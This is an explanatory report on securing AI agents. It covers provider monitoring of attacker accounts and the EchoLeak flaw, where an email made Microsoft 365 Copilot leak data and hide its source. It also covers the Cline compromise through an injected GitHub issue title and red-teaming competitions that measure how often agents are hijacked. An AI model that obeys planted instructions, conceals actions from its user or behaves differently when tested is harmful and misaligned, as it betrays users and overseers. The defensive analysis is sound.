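Mistral Large 2 refused almost nothing, even without a jailbreak. For the other three models, Andriushchenko and colleagues needed only one template, barely changed from earlier work on chatbots. The jailbreak did not noticeably reduce Claude's competence, since Claude scored 82% on the harmless versions of the tasks.

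These models date from 2024, so the figures do not describe current agents. Each task's harmful purpose is also explicit, and the user sends only one message. GTG-1002's operators hid their purpose and divided the work, so an agent could refuse all 110 tasks and still help a group like theirs. The 2026 benchmark *Hidden in Plain Sight*, which divides harmful tasks into innocent-looking steps, is closer to what the group did.

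### Monitoring sessions and accounts

Because a single request may reveal so little, providers also look for patterns across a session or an account. Weak evidence can add up quickly. Let $O_0$ be the odds that an account belongs to an attacker before the provider has seen any requests. After requests $x_1$ to $x_n$, the odds are

$$O_n = O_0 \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i \mid \text{attacker})}{P(x_i \mid \text{ordinary user})}.$$

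Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and an attacker is 1.5 times as likely as an ordinary programmer to send each request. After one request, the probability that the user is an attacker is only about 1 in 6,700. After 23 requests it passes one half, and after 40 it is above 99.9%.

In practice the evidence builds up more slowly, because consecutive requests in a session tend to be similar, whereas the formula treats them as independent. An attacker can also spread the work over several accounts, in which case the provider first has to identify which accounts belong together.

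The provider also has to choose the right things to measure. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100 on their scale, although several low-risk users had tried more techniques than the 30 it used. It stood out because its framework chained the stages of an attack with little human help. Anthropic has therefore expanded its classifiers and probes, and is developing ways to detect long sequences of autonomous actions. Request speed alone is a poor signal, because a legitimate programmer's agent may also send requests faster than a person could type.

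Banning an account does not stop the group behind it from moving to another provider, so shared indicators are useful even after the first provider has acted. Graham asked Congress for stronger channels between AI developers and the government. At the same hearing, Representative Shri Thanedar urged a ten-year extension of a 2015 law that gives companies privacy and liability protection when they share data about threats. The law was due to expire the following month.

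#### Stolen accounts

According to Anthropic's September 2026 report, GTG-1002's methods have spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals, and anyone can now download a similar framework. This makes bans less effective. Some of these attackers use stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software. One hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, mixing the campaign's requests with those of the keys' rightful owners.

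When an attacker uses a stolen key, banning the account cuts off an honest customer. The provider would do better to detect the change in the account's behaviour and cancel the key, but a sudden change can also come from the customer's own work.

#### Privacy

A provider that monitors whole sessions has to keep them for a time, as Anthropic does with Fable 5 customers' data, and sometimes let staff read them. Coding agent sessions are especially sensitive because they may contain a company's unpublished source code and passwords.

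Investigators can also learn a lot about individuals. Anthropic's September report describes two members of another group as undergraduates at a university in Hunan, one of whom was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. This information helps identify attackers, but finding such details requires the provider to monitor honest users too.

Automatic screening reduces the intrusion on users' privacy, because staff need to read only the sessions a program flags. But attackers are so rare that most flagged sessions may still come from honest people, as may most of the requests a filter blocks.

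### Vetted access

Monitoring is least reliable for honest security workers. An authorised tester may do the same things as an intruder, in the same order. Both are then about equally likely to make each request, so the odds in the formula hardly change. The tester differs in having the system owner's permission, which a provider can confirm only by checking facts outside the session.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets defenders keep using its models for higher-risk dual-use work. In Project Glasswing, selected partners use the company's most capable cyber model for defensive work, and Anthropic studies what the model can do before releasing it more widely. OpenAI also has programmes for verified defenders. Such programmes let a provider keep strict filters for the public while still helping verified defenders.

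This works best for people whose employer can vouch for them. Independent researchers and small companies may find it harder to prove that their work is legitimate, and they have to give the provider information about themselves and perhaps their clients. Defenders may also need help before anyone has processed their application, as Hugging Face did after the break-in at its servers.

Checking credentials would make GTG-1002's cover story harder to use, but people with genuine credentials can still have bad intentions. One extortionist in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into. One of the Hunan students had interned at a security company.

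Attackers also try to gain access through organisations that already have it. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, trying to reach an unreleased Claude model. The attacker never reached the model but did steal working API keys from an AI vendor. A key stolen from a verified defender would be more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one, because it would come with weaker filters. Providers therefore still need to monitor verified accounts.

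Some early evidence suggests that stronger safeguards deter or stop attackers. Anthropic found no use of Fable or Mythos models in the misuse it reported for December 2025 to August 2026, except in one case of distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). But Fable 5 was available to the public for only about two of those nine months, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects.

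## EchoLeak, the email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data

GTG-1002's operators were Claude users, so Anthropic could ban them. In a prompt injection, the user is innocent and the attacker may not have an account. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found they could steal an organisation's data by sending one of its employees an email. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, would read the email while answering a question from the employee, then leak the data without anyone clicking anything. Aim called the flaw EchoLeak, and its official identifier is CVE-2025-32711.

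### Instructions planted in data

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of prompt attacks by someone other than the user. Early work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. But chatbots had just begun to search the web and read users' files, and text from those sources entered the prompt alongside the user's request. Anyone who could write such text could steer the model without access to it. Greshake and colleagues called this indirect prompt injection and compared it to running a stranger's code.

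The attacker first puts instructions where a model is likely to find them. This can be a code repository, an email to someone whose assistant reads incoming mail, or a public web page that the attacker then pushes up the search rankings. The instructions may be invisible to people. In tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, text that visitors to a page couldn't see still affected the chatbot reading it. The planted text can also be short if it only tells the model to fetch longer instructions from elsewhere.

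The possible harms included stolen data, false summaries and links to scam sites. An injection could also spread like a worm if an email assistant read it and sent it on to new victims. The attack took little technical skill, because the attacker often had only to state a goal and the model worked out the steps itself. Greshake and colleagues showed individual examples of the attack on Bing Chat, code-completion tools and applications they had built, but did not measure how often it worked. They also foresaw attacks on personal assistants that read email, look up private data and send it out with no person involved, and EchoLeak came close to that two years later.

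### How the email got the data out

Copilot answers questions using retrieval-augmented generation. When an employee asks a question, a search system looks through what they can access, including their mailbox, files and Teams chats, and picks passages that seem relevant. Software adds these passages to the prompt, and the model (OpenAI's GPT-4 at the time) uses them to write an answer. Only employees can use their organisation's Copilot, but anyone can send an employee an email, which Copilot can then search.

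Microsoft had a classifier to catch injections before they reached the model. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), Aim's own account, explains that the researchers worded their email as a request to its human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let it through. Ravia attributes this partly to a shortage of realistic examples for training such classifiers. The filters in Nasr and colleagues' retest had the same weakness, missing injections that read like routine office notes.

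Copilot also had to retrieve the email, and an attacker cannot know what the employee will ask. Many search systems turn each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and rank passages by how closely they match the question:

$$\text{similarity}(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}$$

Here $q$ and $d$ are the lists for the question and the passage, and the result is close to 1 when they are about the same thing. An email about one subject would match few questions, so Aim wrote a long email with sections on many ordinary workplace subjects. The system would then treat it as several passages, at least one of which might match. The researchers did not know whether Copilot's search worked this way, but in their tests Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics. An employee who uses Copilot every day gives the attacker many chances for a match.

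No safeguard stopped Copilot from combining the outside email with internal material. The email contained a request for the most sensitive information in the model's context, which could include the chat history and any files Copilot had fetched. Access controls did not help because Copilot was using the employee's permissions. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes the model draw on trusted data without the user's consent.

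The data still had to leave the organisation. Copilot could not send email by itself, but it could write a link whose address contained the data. When someone follows such a link, whoever runs the server at that address sees the data. Microsoft's filter removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, but it recognised only the usual notation for links and missed a less common one.

A link would have needed a click, so the researchers used an image, which a browser loads automatically. The browser would load images only from approved domains, which did not include the attacker's. Aim's first workaround required the employee to accept an invitation to a SharePoint site. The researchers then found a Microsoft Teams service on an approved domain that would fetch outside addresses on request, and they used it to send the data out.

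Copilot normally cites its sources, which might have alerted the employee. The email asked the reader not to mention the message, and Copilot complied.

### What Microsoft changed

Aim reported the flaw in January. Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak* that Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers did not have to do anything, and that Aim published its findings on 11 June. They report that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot in some contexts, though this means Copilot ignores some relevant messages.

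That July, Microsoft (2025) described its general approach in a post that does not name EchoLeak. Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, such as classifiers, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which rule out a particular attack by design. Deterministic defences include permissions and blocks on known ways of sending data out. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where possible, and tries to design products so that even a successful injection does no harm.

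EchoLeak got past two fixed rules, the link filter and the list of approved domains, because both had gaps. Such a gap lets the attack through every time until someone closes it. A classifier's mistakes are harder to fix because nobody can list all the wordings it will miss.

Microsoft also relies on users' consent for some actions. Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, for example, but a person has to approve and send it. Requiring approval would not have stopped EchoLeak, because loading an image does not look like an action that needs it.

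In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced another defence in its security product Defender for Office 365, which looks for injections in incoming email and quarantines those it identifies with high confidence. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) explains that this happens before the email reaches the mailbox, where an assistant could retrieve it. This prevents many attacks, but it again depends on recognising an injection, and Aim's email avoided detection by reading like an ordinary request.

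#### Were there any victims?

Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers through EchoLeak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft still rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. These scores describe what an attacker could have done. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of an injection to cause "concrete data exfiltration" from a commercial AI product, but only the researchers who reported the flaw are known to have used it this way.

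The method also built on earlier work. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in the same product, found in February 2024 and fixed by Microsoft that July. A phishing email made Copilot search the victim's inbox and hide the results in a link. The victim still had to click the link, and Aim's main advance was to remove that step.

A lack of known victims is weaker evidence for some products than for others. ShadowLeak was a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that users could connect to their Gmail accounts. Hidden text in an email could make the agent search for sensitive messages and visit a web address that contained what it found. The agent did this from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have recorded nothing. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in early August. As with EchoLeak, there were no known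 victims, but only OpenAI would have been well placed to find them.

### The confused deputy

This kind of failure is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. In UT Austin's retelling, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, the compiler had permission to write to a billing file, where it recorded each customer's computer use. Customers could not write to that file, but they could choose the file where the compiler put debugging information. If a customer named the billing file, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills because the compiler had permission to write there.

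The compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the customer, and the operating system did not check which authority the compiler was using. Hardy's remedy was a capability, a token that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. If customers have to supply a capability for the debugging file, they cannot redirect the compiler to the billing file, because they have no capability for that file.

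In EchoLeak, Copilot had the employee's permission to read internal files, but a stranger supplied the request. Hardy's remedy is hard to apply because Copilot receives both parties' requests as one sequence of text, and any part of its answer may depend on both.

David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. The rule came out of a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under it, a model that had read a stranger's email could do only what the stranger could do, so EchoLeak would have failed. The rule would also prevent some useful work. For example, Copilot couldn't compare a supplier's emailed offer with last year's contract, because that requires using an outside email and an internal file together.

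### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers a test that doesn't require knowing how a particular attack works. An agent is dangerous if it has access to private data, reads content that an attacker could have written, and can send data out. Copilot met all three conditions, and removing any one of them would have prevented the theft.

Willison lists 14 earlier cases between April 2023 and February 2025, in products that include ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Anthropic's Claude app. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. Of the elements the attack needs, that is normally the one a product can most easily do without, since an email assistant is of little use if it cannot read the user's email.

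Closing every route is difficult, however. Microsoft points out that an attacker may learn something merely by observing whether an agent uses a tool. Each observation can reveal one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question, so $n$ observations can distinguish $2^n$ possibilities. A six-digit security code has a million possible values, slightly fewer than $2^{20}$, so 20 observations would be enough to reveal it.

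The problem is worse when users assemble their own agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools, lets people combine tools from different sources. One tool might read private files and another might fetch web pages, and nobody has checked whether the two are safe together. A single tool can also combine risky abilities. GitHub's official MCP server let an agent read public bug reports that anyone could file, open private code and publish changes. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to block 95% of injections, a rate he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security.

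The trifecta is a test for data theft only. An agent that can delete files or install software can do damage without access to private data or a way to send anything out. Cutting off the agent's outbound communication would not prevent this, so designers also have to limit what it can do after reading outside content.

### Why databases could be fixed

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection. David C thinks there is a good chance that engineers will never find a fix for prompt injection like the one for SQL injection, although the comparison suggests that they might. Whether he is right depends on how the SQL injection fix works.

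Suppose a website uses SQL, the language of database commands, to look up the customer whose name a visitor has typed. With a parameterised query, the program sends the command with a blank where the name should go, and sends the name separately. The database works out what the command means before it fills in the blank:

$$\text{plan} = \mathrm{parse}(\text{command}), \qquad \text{result} = \mathrm{run}(\text{plan},\, \text{input}).$$

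The first step doesn't use the visitor's input, so the input cannot change the plan. If the visitor types SQL, the database searches for a customer with that text as their name.

A language model has no separate step in which it settles what to do. For every token it writes, it calculates

$$P(\text{next token} \mid \text{instructions},\, \text{content}),$$

and the planted content can affect the result in the same way as the real instructions. Developers could try to build a model that takes in instructions and content through separate channels. The content would still have to influence what the model writes, though, since a summary that did not depend on the email would be useless. The model would have to let the content affect the substance of its answer without letting it change the task.

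SQL has a formal grammar that separates instructions from data in advance, but ordinary language has no such boundary. Aim's email consisted largely of requests to its reader. A good summary would report those requests, so whether they were information or instructions depended on whether Copilot described them or obeyed them.

This supports David C's view of the models themselves, although his argument is about current designs and is not a proof. Training can make a model obey planted text much less often, and models now differ widely in how often they do. But training doesn't rule out such obedience the way a parameterised query rules out SQL injection. Suppliers describe the problem similarly. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on", and Microsoft advises organisations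 to assume that injections are inevitable.

The argument is weaker for a whole product, because an ordinary program around the model can settle the plan before the model reads any outside content. CaMeL does roughly this, and it is close to a parameterised query for tasks that someone can plan in advance. David C himself recommends safeguards outside the model over attempts to keep malicious text away from it. He warns against lists of forbidden phrases, because attackers can reword an attack endlessly, and against any product that claims to stop injections altogether. To judge the risk, he suggests asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. If the organisation could not tolerate that damage, it may be better not to use a language model for the job.

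The history of SQL injection also shows that having a fix is not enough. Researchers described the problem in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few of those sites had protected themselves. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their software.

### Injections on the open web

In April 2026, Google published some evidence of how often people plant injections outside research. It had searched Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. A program first searched for familiar phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. Google then used Gemini to assess the purpose of each passage and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people checked what remained. The later steps were necessary because most of the matches came from articles and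 research papers about prompt injection.

Many of the real injections were harmless, such as pranks that told assistants to change their tone. Some site owners wanted to add context to AI summaries, and some businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over competitors. Others wanted to keep agents away, and one site tried to lure them to a page that never finished loading. Google found a small number of attempts to steal data and several that would delete the files on a user's computer, but most looked like experiments or pranks. It saw little sign of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

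The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could amount to very few pages. The figure also covers only attempts, because the scan did not test whether any agent had read the pages or followed their instructions.

The scan probably missed the most skilful attackers. It did not cover email or most social media, and its first step could find only text that resembled known injections. Aim's email never mentioned AI, so the scan would probably have missed it. The low level of skill that Google observed may therefore partly reflect how it searched. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents can now do more and attackers can automate their work. Forcepoint, a security company, also reported finding injections on the web that week, according to Help Net Security's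 *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

### The compromise of Cline

Cline, an open-source coding assistant, provides stronger evidence of real consequences. In December 2025, its maintainers set up Claude to respond to every new issue (a bug report or request) on GitHub, where they keep the project's code. In *Clinejection*, Adnan Khan (2026) describes a flaw he found in this setup. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, its title went straight into Claude's prompt, and Claude could run commands. An attacker could therefore use the title to tell Claude to install malicious software. Khan tried this on his own copy of the project, and Claude Opus 4.5 complied every time.

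Claude did not have the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. But the project's automated jobs on GitHub shared a cache, a store of files that they reuse to save time. Malicious software installed by Claude could replace files in the cache. The job that published a test version each night would then load those files and run the attacker's code, which could steal the job's credentials. Those credentials also worked for ordinary releases. The maintainers had restricted Claude's own access to the project, but the restrictions did not stop more privileged jobs from using files that Claude could change.

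Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026 and followed up several times. After getting no substantive reply, he published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent the same day. Someone else had apparently used the flaw by then. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue from 28 January whose title closely copied tests that Khan had left in a public repository. Cline tried to cancel the exposed credentials but deleted the wrong one. On 17 February, someone used the credential that was still active to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool, which also installed an autonomous AI agent called OpenClaw.

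The altered version was available for about eight hours. The Hacker News (2026) reports that people downloaded it roughly 4,000 times and that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. A researcher at the security company Endor Labs considered the overall impact low, because OpenClaw is not malicious and the altered version did not install or start its background service. Bargury suspects the intruder was a bounty hunter demonstrating the flaw. The same account had just attacked a test repository that another company had set up for such attempts.

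The known harm was unwanted software on some developers' computers. It could have been much worse, since Cline had recently claimed 5 million installations and an attacker could have used the same credential to deliver software that stole passwords.

The evidence that the break-in began with a prompt injection is strong but circumstantial. Bargury found the planted issue and the package it told Claude to install, but could not recover the script the package was set to download and run. Khan calls the agent the most obvious way in but does not claim to be certain. The rest of the attack used techniques that were already well known, and it might have failed if Cline had answered Khan's first report or cancelled the right credential. Khan advised Cline to let an agent that sorts bug reports read files and use a few necessary GitHub commands, but not run anything else.

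## Competitions and trackers that measure how easily agents are hijacked

When Khan tested Cline's setup, Claude Opus 4.5 obeyed his planted text every time. But *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model was the hardest of 13 to hijack in a public competition, where 0.5% of attempts on it succeeded. Both results can be right, since an agent's behaviour depends on its task, its tools and the wording of the attack. Estimating how often agents are hijacked therefore requires testing them with many scenarios and attackers. Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, has run large competitions of this kind with Britain's AI Security Institute, and in December 2026 it launched a public tracker that compares models.

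### How a hijacking test works

Debenedetti and colleagues published AgentDojo, the benchmark that Nasr and colleagues used, in 2024. Each test combines a task from the user with an injection task from the attacker. For example, the user might ask for a summary of the day's email, and one of the emails contains the attacker's instruction to forward a security code to an outside address. The agent works with simulated tools, and a program checks what it did. The attack succeeds if the agent sent the code to the attacker's address, even if the summary looks normal.

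Nasr and colleagues defined success more strictly in their human competition than for their automated attacks. In the competition, an attack succeeded only if the agent completed both the injection task and the user's task. For automated attacks, the agent had to complete only the injection task.

An agent's success on the user's tasks also shows whether a defence has made it useless. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes PIPETTE, a training method from three universities. A small Qwen model trained with it completed 64.95% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, up from 61.86%. AgentDojo has 97 such tasks, according to VentureBeat, so the gain is three tasks. Under one attack, the PromptGuard filter blocked slightly more injections than PIPETTE did. But PromptGuard discards the whole email or document, including the data the agent needs,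 and the agent it protected finished the user's task only 16% of the time.

As in Nasr and colleagues' retest, fixed attacks made the defence look stronger than adaptive ones did. Off-the-shelf injections worked on agents trained with PIPETTE in less than 0.5% of attempts. Attackers that could rewrite their text about 250 times succeeded in up to 10% of 40 scenarios, though the researchers had picked those 40 because simple attacks already worked there on a model without PIPETTE training. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had seen the same problem earlier, when new attacks sharply raised the hijacking rate on a test whose results had looked reassuring. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that such tests have to keep changing because real attackers adapt to their targets; in a competition, the participants supply the new attacks.

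### A month of attacks on 22 models

In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes in Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming Challenge. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the challenge's 44 scenarios, each of which gave the agent simulated tools and rules to follow, and the attacker a harmful goal. In one, a shopping agent had information showing that its user was 14, and the attacker tried to make it buy a gun. In another, the attacker tried to see another patient's medical records. The 22 models came from eight developers, and participants did not know which model they were attacking. AI systems judged the entries first, and government experts were available to decide appeals.

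Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of those attempts (about 3.4%) got an agent to break its rules. Participants succeeded repeatedly against every model and achieved every type of harmful goal.

Participants' jailbreaks succeeded 5.7% of the time on average, and their prompt injections 27.1%. Both figures are higher than 3.4%, so the organisers must have counted or weighted attempts differently here. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where jailbreaks succeeded 4.2% of the time and prompt injections 36.8%. This is not a controlled comparison, because one of the four categories of goal had no figures for prompt injections. The result does agree with *IH-Benchmark*, in which models resisted users better than they resisted text from tools.

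The organisers then turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models. With one attack per goal, the models failed on 20% to 60% of the goals, and with ten attacks most failed on nearly all of them. These rates are high partly because every attack had already worked on some model. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini also failed, and neither was included in the competition.

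### Attacks that the user does not notice

The competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe covered only prompt injection. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The 41 scenarios involved agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

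In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored whether its final reply concealed the attack, because users often see only that reply.

The published success rates therefore leave out many hijackings that the agent's reply revealed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest success rate of the 13 models at 8.5%, took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the other conditions in about half of those. Claude Opus 4.5 met the other conditions in only 24% of the cases where it took the action, so it must have taken the action in about 2% of attempts, four times its published rate. Concealment makes an attack worse, but leaking a password harms the user even when the reply reveals the leak.

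Attackers could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which is more than most real attackers know. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for single-message attacks, though a more skilled or better-funded attacker might exceed them. On the other hand, most of the models ran without their reasoning mode, which may have made them easier to hijack. When the researchers later reran successful attacks on Kimi K2, 35% worked without reasoning and 30% with it.

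### Transfer, size and capability

In both competitions, attacks that beat well-defended models tended to work on weaker ones too. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Andy Zou of Gray Swan says 15% to 50% of the 2025 attacks also worked on other models. Attacks that beat weaker models work on well-defended ones much less often. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on 15 models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus.

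A benchmark built from attacks on Qwen would thus have given Opus a perfect score. Gray Swan released the text of only 95 attacks, all of which had succeeded against Qwen and failed against every closed model. That makes them fairly safe to publish but of little use for testing the closed models.

Some attacks worked on many tasks as well as many models. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. A single participant submitted all 63 versions of it. Many successful attacks can therefore represent few distinct weaknesses. Help Net Security reports that the PIPETTE researchers trained one copy of a model on 7,132 successful attacks from one automated tool and another copy on 4,282 from a second tool. New attacks hijacked the first copy in at most 19 of the 40 hard scenarios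 and the second in at most 11. The researchers think the first tool had mostly reworded the same few tricks.

Neither competition found that larger or more capable models were reliably harder to hijack. In 2025, more capable models did somewhat better overall, with many exceptions. GPT-4.5, which the organisers say is about ten times the size of GPT-4o, did not resist attacks proportionally better. In the later competition, the correlation between a model's score on hard science questions and its attack success rate was −0.31, which could easily arise by chance with 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had nearly the same science score, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

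Within the Claude family, the more capable models resisted attacks better. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues still conclude that a developer's training methods matter more than a model's capability.

### Compromise "within 15 attacks"

Developers' own reports are hard to compare because they use different tests. VentureBeat found that Anthropic had published injection results for four kinds of agent with Claude Opus 4.8, while OpenAI had covered one kind with GPT-5.5 and Google had published none for Gemini 3. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which opened on 1 December 2026, runs the same benchmarks on models from many developers. Its 17 benchmarks cover subjects from chemical weapons to flattery, and it reports on 78 model releases.

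The prompt-injection results varied widely between models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives compromise rates within 15 attacks of 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, reports a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

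"Within 15 attacks" means that the attacker has up to 15 tries and needs only one success. A tester with a stored pool of attacks can calculate this without running every possible set of 15. If the pool for a scenario contains $n$ attacks and $c$ of them work on the model, the chance that a random 15 include at least one that works is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{15}\bigg/\binom{n}{15}.$$

The tester then averages over the scenarios. If two of a scenario's 40 attacks work, a single attack picked at random succeeds 5% of the time, but a random set of 15 includes at least one that works 62% of the time.

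A model's rate depends heavily on such choices. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from another Gray Swan benchmark, which used attacks the article describes as very strong. These results and those of Dziemian and colleagues together give six quite different figures for one model.

| What the tester measured on Claude Opus 4.5 | Rate |
|---|---|
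| All attempts in the prompt-injection competition | 0.5% |
| Reruns of attacks that had worked on some model | 2.5% |
| One very strong attack | 4.7% |
| At least one success in 10 very strong attacks | 33.6% |
| Competition scenarios in which any attempt succeeded | 35.1% |
| At least one success in 100 very strong attacks | 63% |

If the very strong attacks had been independent, a 4.7% success rate for one attack would have meant a 99% chance that at least one of a hundred would succeed. The measured figure was 63%, which suggests that Opus resisted nearly everything in some scenarios and was fairly easy to hijack in others.

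All the models in the tracker faced the same benchmark, so differences in method can't explain the large gap between the best and worst. Other tests show similar gaps. In a Gray Swan contest that ended on 27 November, people made 5.7 million attempts, and their success rate ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron, which again came last. CAISI found DeepSeek's models easier than leading American ones to trick into sending phishing emails, running malware and leaking login details.

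The order at the top is much less certain, because only 0.2 percentage points separated Argon and Carbon, and Anthropic's models were close behind. The tracker's attacks also come from earlier competitions, so they weren't necessarily designed to beat Argon. Kurakin and colleagues' swarm of agents hijacked Argon in 34% of scenarios. Those scenarios were different, but a persistent attacker who adapts clearly has a better than 2.3% chance.

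Argon may also behave better when it recognises a test. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, notes that Google's safety report found Argon much more aware of being tested than earlier models, with mixed evidence about whether this affects the results. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a rival benchmark built on long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, claims to be the only benchmark known to have succeeded against Carbon. The tracker's 2.5% contradicts that claim, and PromptArmor also sells AI security.

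### Low rates and heavy use

Newer models resist the same attacks better. In Dziemian and colleagues' reruns, 45% of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. The attack success rate within 15 attempts was 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for its successor, Opus 5, compared with 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

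Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, has seen the same trend since the company's first competition in September 2024, when skilled participants could usually jailbreak even the best chatbots within about a day. But he also told Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that attacking agents takes more technical skill than attacking chatbots did, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. Both factors may partly explain a lower success rate in a public contest.

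Even a low rate can cause many hijackings when agents read a great deal. If an agent reads $N$ pages, a share $m$ of them contain planted instructions, and each of these works with probability $s$, the expected number of hijackings is

$$N \times m \times s.$$

Single attacks against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on Gray Swan's benchmark. Suppose an agent with the same vulnerability reads 10,000 pages a day, and one page in 1,000 contains an attack as good as those in the benchmark. The agent would be hijacked about once every 50 days. A company running 1,000 such agents would have about 20 hijackings a day. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's competition rate of 8.5%, it would have about 850 a day.

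The share of pages with planted instructions is a guess, and most attacks now on the web are much cruder than those in the benchmark. Some do try to steal money, such as a page Forcepoint found, reported by Help Net Security, with complete PayPal payment instructions for agents that can spend. Hijackings would also come in clusters, because an attack that works on one copy of a model will often work on the others, and an attacker who finds one can put it on thousands of pages.

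Developers can lower the rate of successful attacks further with defences outside the model. In Anthropic's own test of Opus 5 as a browser agent, 3.7% of attacks succeeded against the model alone, and none succeeded in 129 scenarios with extra safeguards. Those safeguards scan what the model reads for injections and use a separate classifier to review risky actions before the agent takes them.

### Gray Swan's customers

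Gray Swan works for several of the companies whose models it ranks. Kahn reports that it helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Reflection AI paid for the $300,000 in prizes at its autumn 2026 competition. Reflection's model Beam was among the targets, according to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Nvidia helped Gray Swan develop 12 of the tracker's benchmarks.

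Such ties are common among outside evaluators, and an evaluator that depends on developers for income has a reason to avoid embarrassing them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an unequal relationship in which evaluators face potential conflicts of interest and have no uniform rules.

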